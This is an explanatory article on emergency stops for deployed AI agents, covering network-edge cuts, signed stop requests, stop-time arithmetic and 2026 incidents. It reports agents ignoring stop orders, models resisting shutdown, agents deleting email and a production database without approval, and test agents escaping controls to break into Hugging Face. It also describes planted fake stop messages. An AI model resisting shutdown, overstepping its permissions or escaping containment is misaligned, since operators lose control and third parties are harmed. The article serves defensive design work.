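# Kill switches for deployed AI agents: stopping them at the network edge

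## What is a kill switch for an AI agent, and what must it stop?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on other systems, for example by sending an email, changing a record or paying a bill. A kill switch for an agent is a control that halts it in an emergency without relying on the agent's cooperation. By the autumn of 2026, several software companies were selling one. The idea comes from the much older red emergency-stop button on factory machines.

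An ordinary shutdown takes a machine through its steps in order to avoid damaging the equipment. An emergency stop halts the machine as fast as possible, and a panicked person or a bystander can operate it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must always be available, override every other operation of the machine and hold until a person resets it by hand. The reset alone must not restart the machine. The design must also let someone decide to press the button without considering the consequences, so the designer has to consider them in advance.

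Lee, Kim and Park (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*. They observe that on the factory floor, the ability to halt is "a property of the deployment environment rather than of the process itself". A lathe's stop button breaks a circuit and cuts power to the motor, whatever the lathe is doing.

The analogy is weak in two ways. A lathe stops being dangerous when it stops moving, and cutting its one power supply stops it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull" for strong AI systems, because they run across many computers. ISO's clause about consequences is also harder to meet for an agent. Somebody who stops one halfway through a payment run leaves some suppliers paid and others unpaid, and may not know which. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, observes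 that operators hesitate to use an emergency stop when the signal is ambiguous, and that small incidents grow expensive in the meantime. MuleSoft is promoting its own undo feature, but the claim seems plausible. An agent's kill switch meets ISO's clause only if somebody has worked out beforehand what state a stop would leave the work in.

ISO also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. The same principle suits agents, because a spending limit that prevents bad payments is better than a switch that stops them after the first few.

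### The parts of a deployed agent

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model only produces text. The harness sends it text, reads the reply, executes any tool call in it and returns the result to the model for the next round. Every action in the outside world goes through the harness or through something the harness started.

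Somebody who has to stop an agent needs to know which parts can still act. These are the model, the harness, the tools, the credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that the tools present to other systems), the network path, any queued jobs, and any sub-agents, meaning further agents that the first one started. Mondaq, a legal-information site, gives a different list in its description of Singapore's governance framework for agents. It names the model and its instructions, memory, planning and tools, which is useful for explaining how an agent arrives at an action.

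A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle its invoices. The company is the *operator*, which deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does. The agent reads suppliers' emailed bills, checks them against the accounts and pays them. Forty copies run at once, in two cloud regions and one office. The company rents the model from a *model provider*, which runs it on its own servers, and the harnesses reach it over the network. Each copy holds tokens for email, accounts and payments. Each makes one tool call every two seconds and can upload at 100 Mbit/s, so together they make 20 calls a second and could upload 4 Gbit/s, or half a gigabyte of the company's files every second. Some work can continue after the loop that started it has stopped. For example, one copy may have queued a payment run at the bank for six o'clock, and another may have started a sub-agent to chase a missing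 purchase order.

Suppose the copies start paying forged bills at 2 p.m. The *stop time* is the time from the first harmful action to the last one that gets through. The number of harmful actions that get through depends on how soon the company acts and where it cuts the copies off.

### Five places to cut

The company could cut off the model. The provider can refuse to perform inference, the computation that turns the text a model receives into a reply. Without replies, the loop has nothing new to execute, but the harness is still running with all its access tokens and will finish the tool calls from the last reply. The six o'clock payment run still goes ahead. If the company's engineers set the harness to switch to a second provider if the first fails, as a cautious team might for reliability, the loop may hardly pause.

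Killing the running process ends the harness and the loop for that copy of the agent. A sub-agent with its own process survives, and the tokens still work for any program that holds them. Cloud platforms also replace dead processes to keep services up, so a platform set to maintain forty copies will start a new one when one dies. CrowdStrike, a security company, appears to have designed its kill switch to deal with this problem. The switch came out on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes its three measures: it stops the agent from executing, keeps it from relaunching on a given machine or group of machines, and bars it from the company network. TechRadar adds that the first measure at first works at a gateway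 and will reach the agent's own machine "soon".

Revoking the credentials leaves the agent running, but in principle the bank and the accounts system will refuse its calls. Some systems check a token with its issuer on every call. Others accept any token until the expiry date written into it, so revocation may not affect them for some time. Revocation also doesn't prevent harm that requires no company credential. For example, a copy that has already read the supplier files can send them to an outside address without a payment token.

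A cut at the network stops all of a copy's outward traffic, whatever token it carries. The invoice agent's model runs at a provider, so the cut also blocks calls to the model, and the agent's loop can't continue. If the company ran the model on its own machines, inside the barrier, the loop would carry on. NVIDIA describes its OpenShell sandbox as sending every outbound connection, including model calls, through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can refuse it. The process survives the cut, with everything in its memory, and can still reach local files and any system inside the same boundary, which may include the company's accounts. The cut also doesn't stop *in-flight actions*, those already handed to another system when the stop order arrives. For example, the bank will execute the six o'clock run even if the copy that booked it can no longer connect.

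The remaining option is to block the agent at the receiving system. The bank freezes payments from the account, the mail host refuses the sender, or the accounts become read-only. Only this cut can stop an action already in progress, and it works whatever state the agent is in and whoever has its tokens. But the company has to arrange a separate freeze for each system the agent can reach, which requires a complete list of them. Freezing the payments account also blocks the staff who pay wages from it.

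Homeland Security Newswire describes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation checks that an agent ordered to stop can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail the other. A network cut can block most of its access while the process keeps running. Killing one process stops only that copy of the agent, and its tokens still give access to the same systems. Vendors tend to treat the two checks as one. MuleSoft blocks a quarantined agent at all of its model proxies at once and claims that alternate proxy paths and automatic retries then have no effect. Its post reports no tests, and the claim can hold at most for traffic that goes through those proxies. The block would not stop a payment waiting at the bank, because that payment does not go through them.

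The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, addresses the same problem in physical machines. When machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. For an invoice agent, the equivalent of that equipment is the sub-agent and the queue at the bank.

### How hard to stop, and how many copies

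The same regulation separates a normal stop, which cuts power to the machine's moving parts, from an operational stop, which leaves it on. Whoever builds an operational stop must provide for monitoring and maintaining the stopped condition. The same distinction applies to agents. *Stopping* an agent ends its run, and somebody has to start it afresh. *Pausing* suspends the loop but keeps the agent's memory and its place in the work. TechTarget, a technology publisher, calls this a session quarantine, which suspends a problematic thread or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. A pause is convenient but needs monitoring, because everything the agent needs to resume is still in place, and if the hold fails, the agent starts running again.

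*Throttling* only slows the agent down. If the company limits each copy to one payment a minute, it gains time to investigate, but each of those payments may still go to the forger. TechTarget includes rate governors among the things to build when implementing a kill switch, but a throttle, though useful, doesn't meet the definition above. TechTarget also lists circuit breakers as a type of kill switch, but a circuit breaker is better thought of as a trigger. It monitors a measure such as spending and automatically triggers a stop, a pause or a throttle.

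A kill switch also has a scope, which ISO calls the "span of control" of a stop device, meaning the predetermined section of the machinery that it governs. MuleSoft offers four scopes: a single request, a session, an individual agent instance, or a tenant, which Axios describes as an entire company account. In the invoice example, these might be one payment, one exchange about one bill, one copy of the agent, and every agent the company has. Stopping a single request is right if one garbled bill caused the trouble. If the fault lies in instructions that all forty copies share, stopping one copy leaves thirty-nine paying the forger. The company then needs a *global interrupt*, one stop order that applies to every running copy of an agent, or to every agent of an operator. CrowdStrike's relaunch block covers a machine or group of machines, so copies elsewhere would need their own order.

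A kill switch with a wide scope can stop healthy agents along with the faulty one. MuleSoft describes operators whose only option is to tear down the runtime, the shared environment in which all their agents run. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, calls a universal AI switch "near impossible to implement today" in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* and compares it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents, and a global interrupt in the operator's sense only has to stop those.

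### How the order travels

A stop order is *in-band* if it goes through the channel the agent reads, such as a message telling the model to stop, and *out-of-band* if it goes through a channel the agent neither reads nor controls. The "external kill switch" that Lee and colleagues study is in-band despite its name, because it is text placed in the web pages an agent visits. They identify two ways such text can fail. It may never reach the model, which is a failure of delivery, or the model may read it and continue anyway, which is a failure of compliance. An out-of-band order can also fail in delivery, but it does not depend on the model's compliance.

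TechTarget puts the switch outside both the harness and the model's reasoning loop. This design makes sense as long as an agent might ignore a stop command, and Lee and colleagues found that models sometimes halt and sometimes don't. TechTarget argues that an agent able to ignore the command logically must do so, which is too strong given that finding.

An out-of-band stop order starts at a *control service*, which records and distributes stop orders, and ends at an *enforcement point*, a device or program that can itself refuse an agent's traffic or action. The link between them may break just when a stop is needed. An enforcement point *fails open* if it then lets traffic pass and *fails closed* if it blocks it. Emergency-stop buttons have long used a normally closed switch, which carries current as long as all is well, so a broken wire stops the machine. TechTarget recommends something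 similar for agents, a locked or limited mode if the control system loses its connection. The drawback is that an ordinary network fault also stops the company from paying its bills.

A *lease* applies the same principle to the agent's permission to run, which expires unless something renews it. A train's dead man's handle works the same way, applying the brakes if the driver lets go. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended a similar measure in comments to IT Brew, credentials with a time limit, "the point being that the agents don't operate in perpetuity".

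A natural place for an enforcement point is the *network edge*, the last point under the operator's control that traffic passes on its way to outside systems. Engineers call the traffic leaving the agent's environment *egress*. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, describes a boundary where a single proxy handles traffic both to and from the agent. The invoice company has three edges, one in the office and one in each of its two cloud regions. The office edge is a box that someone can unplug, while the cloud edges are software on rented machines and have to be changed through the cloud provider's management services.

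### The design question

If the model does not cooperate, operators cannot rely on in-band orders, but this does not affect the five cuts because none of them requires the model to do anything. The cuts face a harsher test if the cloud's management services also accept no commands, because copies of the model running there may keep running.

| Cut | Who or what must respond | If the cloud does not answer |
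|---|---|---|
| Model inference | The model provider | The provider may be out of reach too; only a block on the route to the model remains |
| Running process | The cloud platform, or the machine in the office | Staff can switch off the office copies by hand; the cloud copies run on |
| Credentials | The services that issue and check the tokens | If those services are in the cloud, tokens may stay good until they expire |
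| Network | The enforcement point at each edge | The office edge still blocks; a cloud edge blocks only if it already has the order or fails closed |
| Receiving system | The bank, the mail host, the accounts system | Each depends on where it runs; the bank may still act on a telephone call |

The company can improve two of these rows in advance by issuing short-lived tokens and by installing edges that close when they receive no message from the control service. Of the two, only the network cut also stops calls to the model and uploads that need no token.

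## Can the model or its provider be relied on to stop the agent?

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. The invoice company could send its forty copies a message, and a copy that obeyed would finish the entry it was on, list what it had paid and wait. Several researchers ran experiments in 2025 and 2026 to measure how often models obey.

### Asking an agent to leave, and asking it to stop

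Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how agents respond to the Recuse Signal. A server sends this notice as a line of text in a fixed format, with a plain-English explanation asking any AI agent that reads it to withdraw. Like robots.txt, the file websites use to ask search engines' crawlers to stay away from certain pages, the signal is a request that nothing enforces. Munirathinam says it is not a security control.

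In the first experiment, the notice appeared when the agents logged in to a server to report how full its disk was, a harmless task for which they had valid credentials. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, withdrew in all ten runs, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs. Without the notice, the OpenAI models finished the task every time. Munirathinam then told the agents that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four out of five runs, which is arguably what an authorised agent should do. Claude Code still withdrew, because it gave more weight to the server's notice than to a claim of permission in its prompt.

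Withdrawal rates were lower in a later round of twenty runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced garbled output in most runs, registered the notice in three and withdrew in none of those. Munirathinam also tried two milder notices. A request to slow down had no measurable effect on the number of commands. The other notice was a bare warning that the agent was supposed to acknowledge before continuing, but none did in a hundred runs.

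A login notice reaches an agent before it starts work, but a kill switch has to stop one that is already working. Munirathinam tested the latter by having agents running on the same two OpenAI models check a server's health with a handful of read-only commands and write a summary. After the first or second command, the agents received an order to halt, either appended to the command's output or sent as a message in the conversation. The agents did not stop in any of the forty runs. They issued about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the number left in the job.

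The route did affect whether the agents noticed the order. They mentioned it in all twenty runs when it came as a message, typically after finishing the job, but in none of the twenty when it appeared in command output. Munirathinam concedes that an agent that runs two more harmless commands and then reports the halt may be winding up rather than defying the order. The invoice agent could also run two more commands before reporting the halt, and those might be payments to the forger.

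Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same server, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Yet GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at login, whereas Gemini, the only one of the three models to stop mid-task, withdrew at login in barely half its runs. An operator who tests a model only at login or only mid-task therefore learns little about how it will behave in the other situation.

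In Munirathinam's last experiment, stopping no longer depended on the model. A small program in the harness searched every tool result for the halt line and ended the loop when it found it. Across six models, the program stopped all 120 runs with a halt and none of the 60 runs without one. On the same task, the halt line alone stopped 28 of 120 runs (23%). Twenty of those were Gemini runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100.

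Munirathinam points out that the perfect score is unsurprising, because the program was written to end the loop. The runs confirmed only that it could handle the way six real models call tools, on a mock task. The program can stop only loops that the operator has wrapped, so it can't stop a sub-agent running elsewhere. Also, anyone who can write the halt line into a tool result can stop a healthy agent.

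### How the models of 2026 respond to a shutdown request

Munirathinam's samples are small, the tasks benign and most of the models old by the standards of late 2026. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer results from a larger sample. The researchers took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut them off partway through, inserted a request to shut down and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 trials, combining seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points. A model failed if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or proposed more work. Since an agent has good reason to distrust stray text telling it to stop, it could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

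With the signature check available, the models failed in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. The failure rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' sessions, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Biyani and colleagues also ran SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 without the signature. In a further test, they planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. The right response to these was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows.

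| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted stop, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

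When stop requests are unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator tends to obey strangers too. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when it should have, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped for only one fake but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. Once it could check the signature, it ignored no genuine requests. That is a good argument for signing stop requests, although the set-up also named a trusted operator and reminded the model to check, so it is unclear which part helped. Fake requests are a practical worry for the invoice company, because a supplier could halt its payments with a line of text in a bill.

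Signed requests did not always stop the model. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models cited unfinished work, and Kimi treated a warning that its budget was nearly spent as a reason to hurry. The wording of the request also mattered. Qwen failed in 18.2% of the SWE-chat trials in which the request was a plain instruction to stop now. Without the signature check, 77% of failures were silent, meaning that the model continued the task without refusing. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss these.

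A small failure rate matters more when an operator has to stop forty copies of an agent. If the copies fail independently, at least one will keep running after about one stop order in nine at GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate of 0.3%, and after about four in five at Kimi's 3.9%. Copies that share a model and instructions probably tend to fail together, so failures would be rarer but would involve more copies at once.

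These trials have limits. Biyani and colleagues blocked every command the models proposed, so a model could only say it was stopping, and no process ended. They did not test whether an agent would try to prevent the stop order from being sent. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that a transcript came from a test at about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks. Their estimate for SWE-chat was 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave real deployments in a reference set, so the SWE-chat figures may be more realistic.

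Earlier evidence is harder to interpret. When Schlatter and colleagues warned models partway through a task that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, some interfered with the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how much this proves. An explicit instruction to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in OpenAI's o3, and most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. In Grok 4, however, avoidance fell only to 72%. Grok 4.6 did far better in the newer trials. The two tests are too different to show that it improved, but an operator would be unwise to assume that a result for one version of a model applies to the next.

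Firmer standing instructions may not help either. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the models Schlatter and colleagues tested resisted shutdown more when the command to allow it moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and should carry more weight. It also notes that nobody has base rates for this resistance in real deployments.

An agent may fail to stop without resisting. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that, among web agents built on six models, even capable ones often kept acting on outdated assumptions after users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. To the operator, this looks much like defiance, and the agent takes no less time to stop.

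As *The Law of Stop* observes, a reply in which a model resists shutdown takes effect only when the harness executes it, and an operator who controls the harness can refuse to execute it. This is true of all these failures, but it doesn't help the owner of a website that somebody else's agent is attacking, who doesn't control that agent's harness.

### Stopping somebody else's agent with text

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called KillBench for that owner, who wants to halt a malicious agent but can only change the pages it reads. They gave its 550 harmful requests, which cover eight categories including harassment and the collection of personal data, to agents built on five models. The stop text appears on the second page each agent opens.

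The researchers compared four texts. The first was a fake system message ordering the agent to halt, and the second was a legal notice citing computer-misuse statutes. The third was a string of characters that a program had tuned to provoke refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, was a passage they chose by automated trial and error to make leading models conclude that their task was illegitimate.

Excluding agents that refused the task unprompted, AutoGuard immediately stopped 47% of agents on average, the fake system message 46%, the legal notice 23% and the tuned string 4%. Results varied widely between agents. AutoGuard stopped 98% of the Grok-4.3 agents that could also see images of the pages, but only 22% of text-only agents running on Google's Gemma 4. When the agent's own instructions told it to disregard such messages, AutoGuard's average fell to 16%. AutoGuard stopped 39% of agents running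 on an uncensored version of Qwen that anyone can download, while the legal notice stopped almost none. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once. They also made sure that the agents saw the text, so rates on real websites would probably be lower.

The text also stops agents that are doing legitimate tasks. Agents running on GPT-5.2 succeeded at these tasks 79% of the time with no stop text on the page, 22% with AutoGuard, and less than 1% with the fake system message. A bank that put such text on its payment pages would block its customers' legitimate agents as well as the forger's.

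A stop text, however well written, is one of many inputs that shape the model's next reply, and it works only if the model gives it more weight than the task. The operator of a malicious agent chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides how it reads a page, and so has more influence over whether the text works than whoever wrote the text.

### A deployment in which typed commands failed

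OpenClaw is open-source software that runs an agent on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's account on his blog with her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that she terminated it there, but describes the whole case cautiously because it rests on her own report.

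Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness condenses the history of a long session, and her instruction to wait for approval was lost. This explains why the agent began deleting mail, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. She may be judging herself too harshly, given how OpenClaw handles incoming messages.

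According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which describes the software as it worked later in the year, a message that arrives during a run does not interrupt a tool call already under way. By default, the harness tries to pass the message on before the model's next decision. Two other settings hold ordinary messages until the run ends, and another, "interrupt", aborts the active run. openskynet, a modified copy of OpenClaw, preserves what seems to be an older version of the documentation, in which the default was to hold messages until the run ended.

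Nobody has published Yue's setting. If it was that default, her orders may have sat in a queue while the model kept deleting without ever having received them. In Lee and colleagues' terms, this would be a failure of delivery, and even a perfectly obedient model would have kept deleting.

The developers responded within days by changing the harness. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run. A phrase works only if it is the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the examples in the release notes. A person in a panic cannot be expected to remember which words work, which is one reason ISO's emergency stop is a button. Yue could run to the machine her agent was on. The invoice company's staff can do the same for the copies in its office, but not for those in the cloud.

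### What the provider can switch off

A model provider can stop an agent whether or not the model complies. A harness identifies itself to the provider with a key, a secret string that it sends with every request. Once the company or the provider disables the key, the provider refuses any request that carries it. The provider can also close an endpoint, the network address that receives requests for a model, which affects every customer who uses it. It might also withdraw the model altogether, perhaps on a government's order.

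Disabling a key could work very well for the invoice agent. If all forty copies use the same key and no other program does, one action cuts every copy off from the model, in both cloud regions and the office, without anybody logging in to those machines. This is close to a global interrupt. It also works while the company's own cloud is down, if the model runs elsewhere and the company can still reach the provider.

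Whether staff can easily stop one agent by revoking its key depends largely on how the company has distributed its keys. If the helpdesk's chatbot and the invoice agent share a key, revoking it stops both, so staff may hesitate. Giving each copy of an agent its own key avoids this, but stopping forty copies then means revoking forty keys. One key for each kind of agent seems a reasonable compromise.

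Somebody also has to reach the provider, which may take less than a minute for an administrator who is already signed in to its control panel. An administrator who has lost access, or who needs the provider to close an endpoint, has to convince its support staff to act. An agent making 20 tool calls a second can make up to 12,000 during ten minutes on the telephone.

An automatic fallback to another provider undoes this stop, and there can be many possible replacements. Biyani and colleagues reached all seven of their models, each from a different developer, through a single intermediary, OpenRouter. An operator who wants to use the provider as a stop must also be able to disable every fallback or block the route to all of them at the network edge.

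Some agents run on a local model with no outside provider, so nobody outside can disable the model by revoking a key. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) supports models from OpenAI and Meta, but also guides users through setting up a local model suited to their computer. The uncensored model in KillBench is also local, and no provider can take back a downloaded copy. The same version of OpenClaw resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart, so the agent may continue them once an operator restores the model and restarts the software.

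Even with no fallback and no local model, the harness still runs the tool calls from the last reply. OpenClaw does not skip any calls in a parallel batch, even if the user has sent a new message in the meantime. If the invoice agent's last reply included ten payment calls, the harness can still make all ten payments.

### The case for asking first

Asking an agent to stop still has advantages over a network cut, and it takes only about as much effort as sending a message. Under Munirathinam's standard, an agent that receives a halt should take only the minimal step needed to leave things safe, then report what it did and why it stopped. An agent halted after paying six of ten suppliers can report which six it paid, whereas after a network cut the staff would have to work that out from the bank's records. Munirathinam also gives each request an identifier, so that a log can show who received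 an order to stop and when.

Operators will also have many routine reasons to stop an agent, such as an outdated price list or an audit. In these cases, nobody is attacking the company, the model has no particular reason to continue, and a few extra steps do little harm. When the request to stop was signed, the best models in Biyani and colleagues' trials complied at least 99.7% of the time. A request is probably the better tool for these stops, and cutting the agent's network access every time would leave a lot of work half-finished.

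Asking the agent to stop takes time, which is a drawback in an emergency. A reply saying that it has stopped is only text from the model, so the company still has to check that the tool calls have stopped. A sensible procedure is to send the request, wait a fixed number of seconds, and then cut the agent off whatever it has replied. The invoice agent could make up to a hundred more tool calls in five seconds. That is tolerable when a price list is out of date, but when the copies are already paying forged bills, the company should cut them off immediately and work out afterwards which suppliers it has paid.

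## How quickly must the switch act?

When the invoice company's forty copies start paying forged bills at 2 p.m., four things have to happen before the payments end. An alarm has to register the problem, somebody has to decide to stop the copies, the order has to reach the three network edges, and each edge has to start refusing traffic. The stop time is the sum of these delays:

stop time = detection + decision + propagation + enforcement

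Suppose the alarm goes off after 20 seconds, and the employee on duty needs another 30 to read it and press the button. The order reaches the edges in 2 seconds, and each edge applies it in a tenth of a second. The total is 52.1 seconds.

The harm is roughly the rate of harmful actions multiplied by the stop time, and the data lost is roughly the upload speed multiplied by the stop time. At 20 tool calls a second, the copies make 1,042 calls before the edges close. At half a gigabyte a second, they upload 26 GB of the company's files.

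Both figures are upper limits for these forty copies. The agent also reads mail and looks up purchase orders, so if one call in ten is a payment, the forger receives about a hundred payments. But if the copies start sub-agents, the rate rises during the stop time and the multiplication gives too low a figure.

Detection and decision take 50 of the 52.1 seconds. An employee who decided in 15 seconds instead of 30 would prevent 300 tool calls, compared with 42 if the vendor cut propagation and enforcement time to zero.

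The company could also let software issue the stop order without waiting for a human decision. If a program watching the payments needs 2 seconds to recognise a problem, the stop time falls to 4.1 seconds, during which the copies make 82 calls and upload 2 GB. Refineries and chemical plants already use safety systems that halt a process once they identify hazardous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). A program acting on two seconds of evidence will sometimes stop forty healthy copies, so the company has to choose its alarm threshold carefully.

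A fifth delay, *draining*, applies if the edge lets open connections finish. Network engineers often allow this during maintenance to avoid breaking legitimate transfers. In an emergency, if the edges gave open connections 30 seconds to finish, uploads already under way could send another 15 GB, more than seven times what the copies send in the whole 4.1 seconds. An emergency stop should close open connections immediately, even though this will break some legitimate transfers.

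### A slower agent or a faster switch

Machine-safety engineers do a similar calculation when they install a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when a hand breaks one of them. The traditional formula for the minimum distance S between the curtain and the blade is S = K × T + C. K is the speed of the approaching hand, and T is the time the machine takes to stop after the hand breaks a beam. C is an allowance for how far the hand can reach in before the curtain detects it.

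The engineer can't slow the hand down, so they can only shorten T or move the curtain back. The operator of an agent can also limit how fast the agent acts.

Suppose the invoice company keeps its slow human trigger but caps each copy's uploads at 1 Mbit/s. Together the copies can then send 5 MB a second, so they upload 260 MB in 52.1 seconds. That is a hundredth of the original loss, and about an eighth of what they would upload with an automatic trigger and no cap.

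| Arrangement | Stop time | Tool calls | Data uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision, no cap | 52.1 s | 1,042 | 26 GB |
| Automatic trigger, no cap | 4.1 s | 82 | 2 GB |
| Human decision, uploads capped | 52.1 s | 1,042 | 260 MB |
| Automatic trigger, uploads capped | 4.1 s | 82 | 20 MB |

A standing cap can therefore matter more than a faster switch. It is separate from the switch and is the cheapest improvement available to the company. It also works before anyone has noticed a problem, without anyone having to press a button.

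But the cap has to suit the harm. A payment order is only a few hundred bytes, so a limit on uploads doesn't slow forged payments, and the table shows the same 1,042 calls with and without it. The company needs a separate limit on payments. If each copy can make one payment a minute, the forger gets at most forty before the edges close. A small volume of data can also be a large loss. A stolen password takes up less space than a supplier's record, and if each record is a kilobyte, 260 MB holds 260,000 of them, which is probably every supplier the company has ever had.

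A cap can also delay the alarm. The 260 MB figure holds only if the alarm still goes off after 20 seconds. If the alarm instead goes off once the copies have sent 10 GB, which takes 20 seconds at full speed, capped copies take more than half an hour to trigger it, and by then they have sent the same 10 GB. A company that lowers the cap therefore also has to lower the alarm threshold.

A bandwidth limit also slows legitimate work. A copy limited to 1 Mbit/s takes 80 seconds to send a 10 MB scan. That delay is acceptable for an invoice agent, which mostly receives documents and sends short messages. The limit would be impractical for an agent that edits video, so its operator would have to rely more on a fast switch.

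### Harm that takes a single call

Multiplying a rate by a time makes sense when harm builds up through many similar actions, but in the best-known agent accident of 2026, one action did all the damage.

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database its customers depended on and the backups stored alongside it, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the account that founder Jer Crane posted on X, which says that Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted everything in a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours.

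The employee in the invoice example would not have seen an alarm until eleven seconds after the deletion was over. Whether the automatic trigger could have helped depends on what the nine seconds include. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* applies the figure to the entire sequence. If the agent did something suspicious before the call that deleted the database, a trigger with a stop time of 4.1 seconds might have stopped it in time. Once Railway had received the call, only Railway could have blocked it.

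In the light-curtain formula, a loss like this belongs under C, the distance a hand travels before the sensor can react. A faster machine brake doesn't reduce C. Similarly, a faster kill switch would not have reduced PocketOS's loss, but narrower permissions might have. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* blames broad token access, permitted destructive calls, weak human approval and the design of the backups. Railway later said it had recovered the data and patched the part of its system involved, but PocketOS's customers had already gone more than a day without their reservations.

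Eleven days after the deletion, Bill McDermott, chief executive of the business-software company ServiceNow, told the story to an audience of 25,000 in Las Vegas. Lichtenberg reports in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (2026) that he was promoting a product that includes a kill switch. The story does little to support the case for that feature, since nobody could have read an alert and pressed a button in time. It better supports the product's other functions, which include cataloguing a company's agents and enforcing their permissions.

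Security companies also cite short times for attacks by criminals. TechRadar's *'Every organization has to invest in getting this right'* reports that Sumit Dhawan, chief executive of Proofpoint, described a 27-second "cyber heist" in a London keynote to illustrate how quickly attackers now work. This is weak evidence of how fast a company's own agent could leak files, because it is an anecdote about attackers, not a controlled test. But if a heist of that length began at 2 p.m., it would end seven seconds after the invoice company's employee started reading the alarm.

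### Eleven days at OpenAI

The longest real delays have been far longer than any in the invoice example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed timeline in UTC.

| Date | Event |
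|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes one compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity testing resumes |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
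| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, blocks new runs and cuts outbound traffic |

The agents were on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert of 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Detection took up 98% of the time between the first internet access and the first stops. Even a perfect kill switch, pressed the moment the alert arrived, would have saved OpenAI only 2% of that time.

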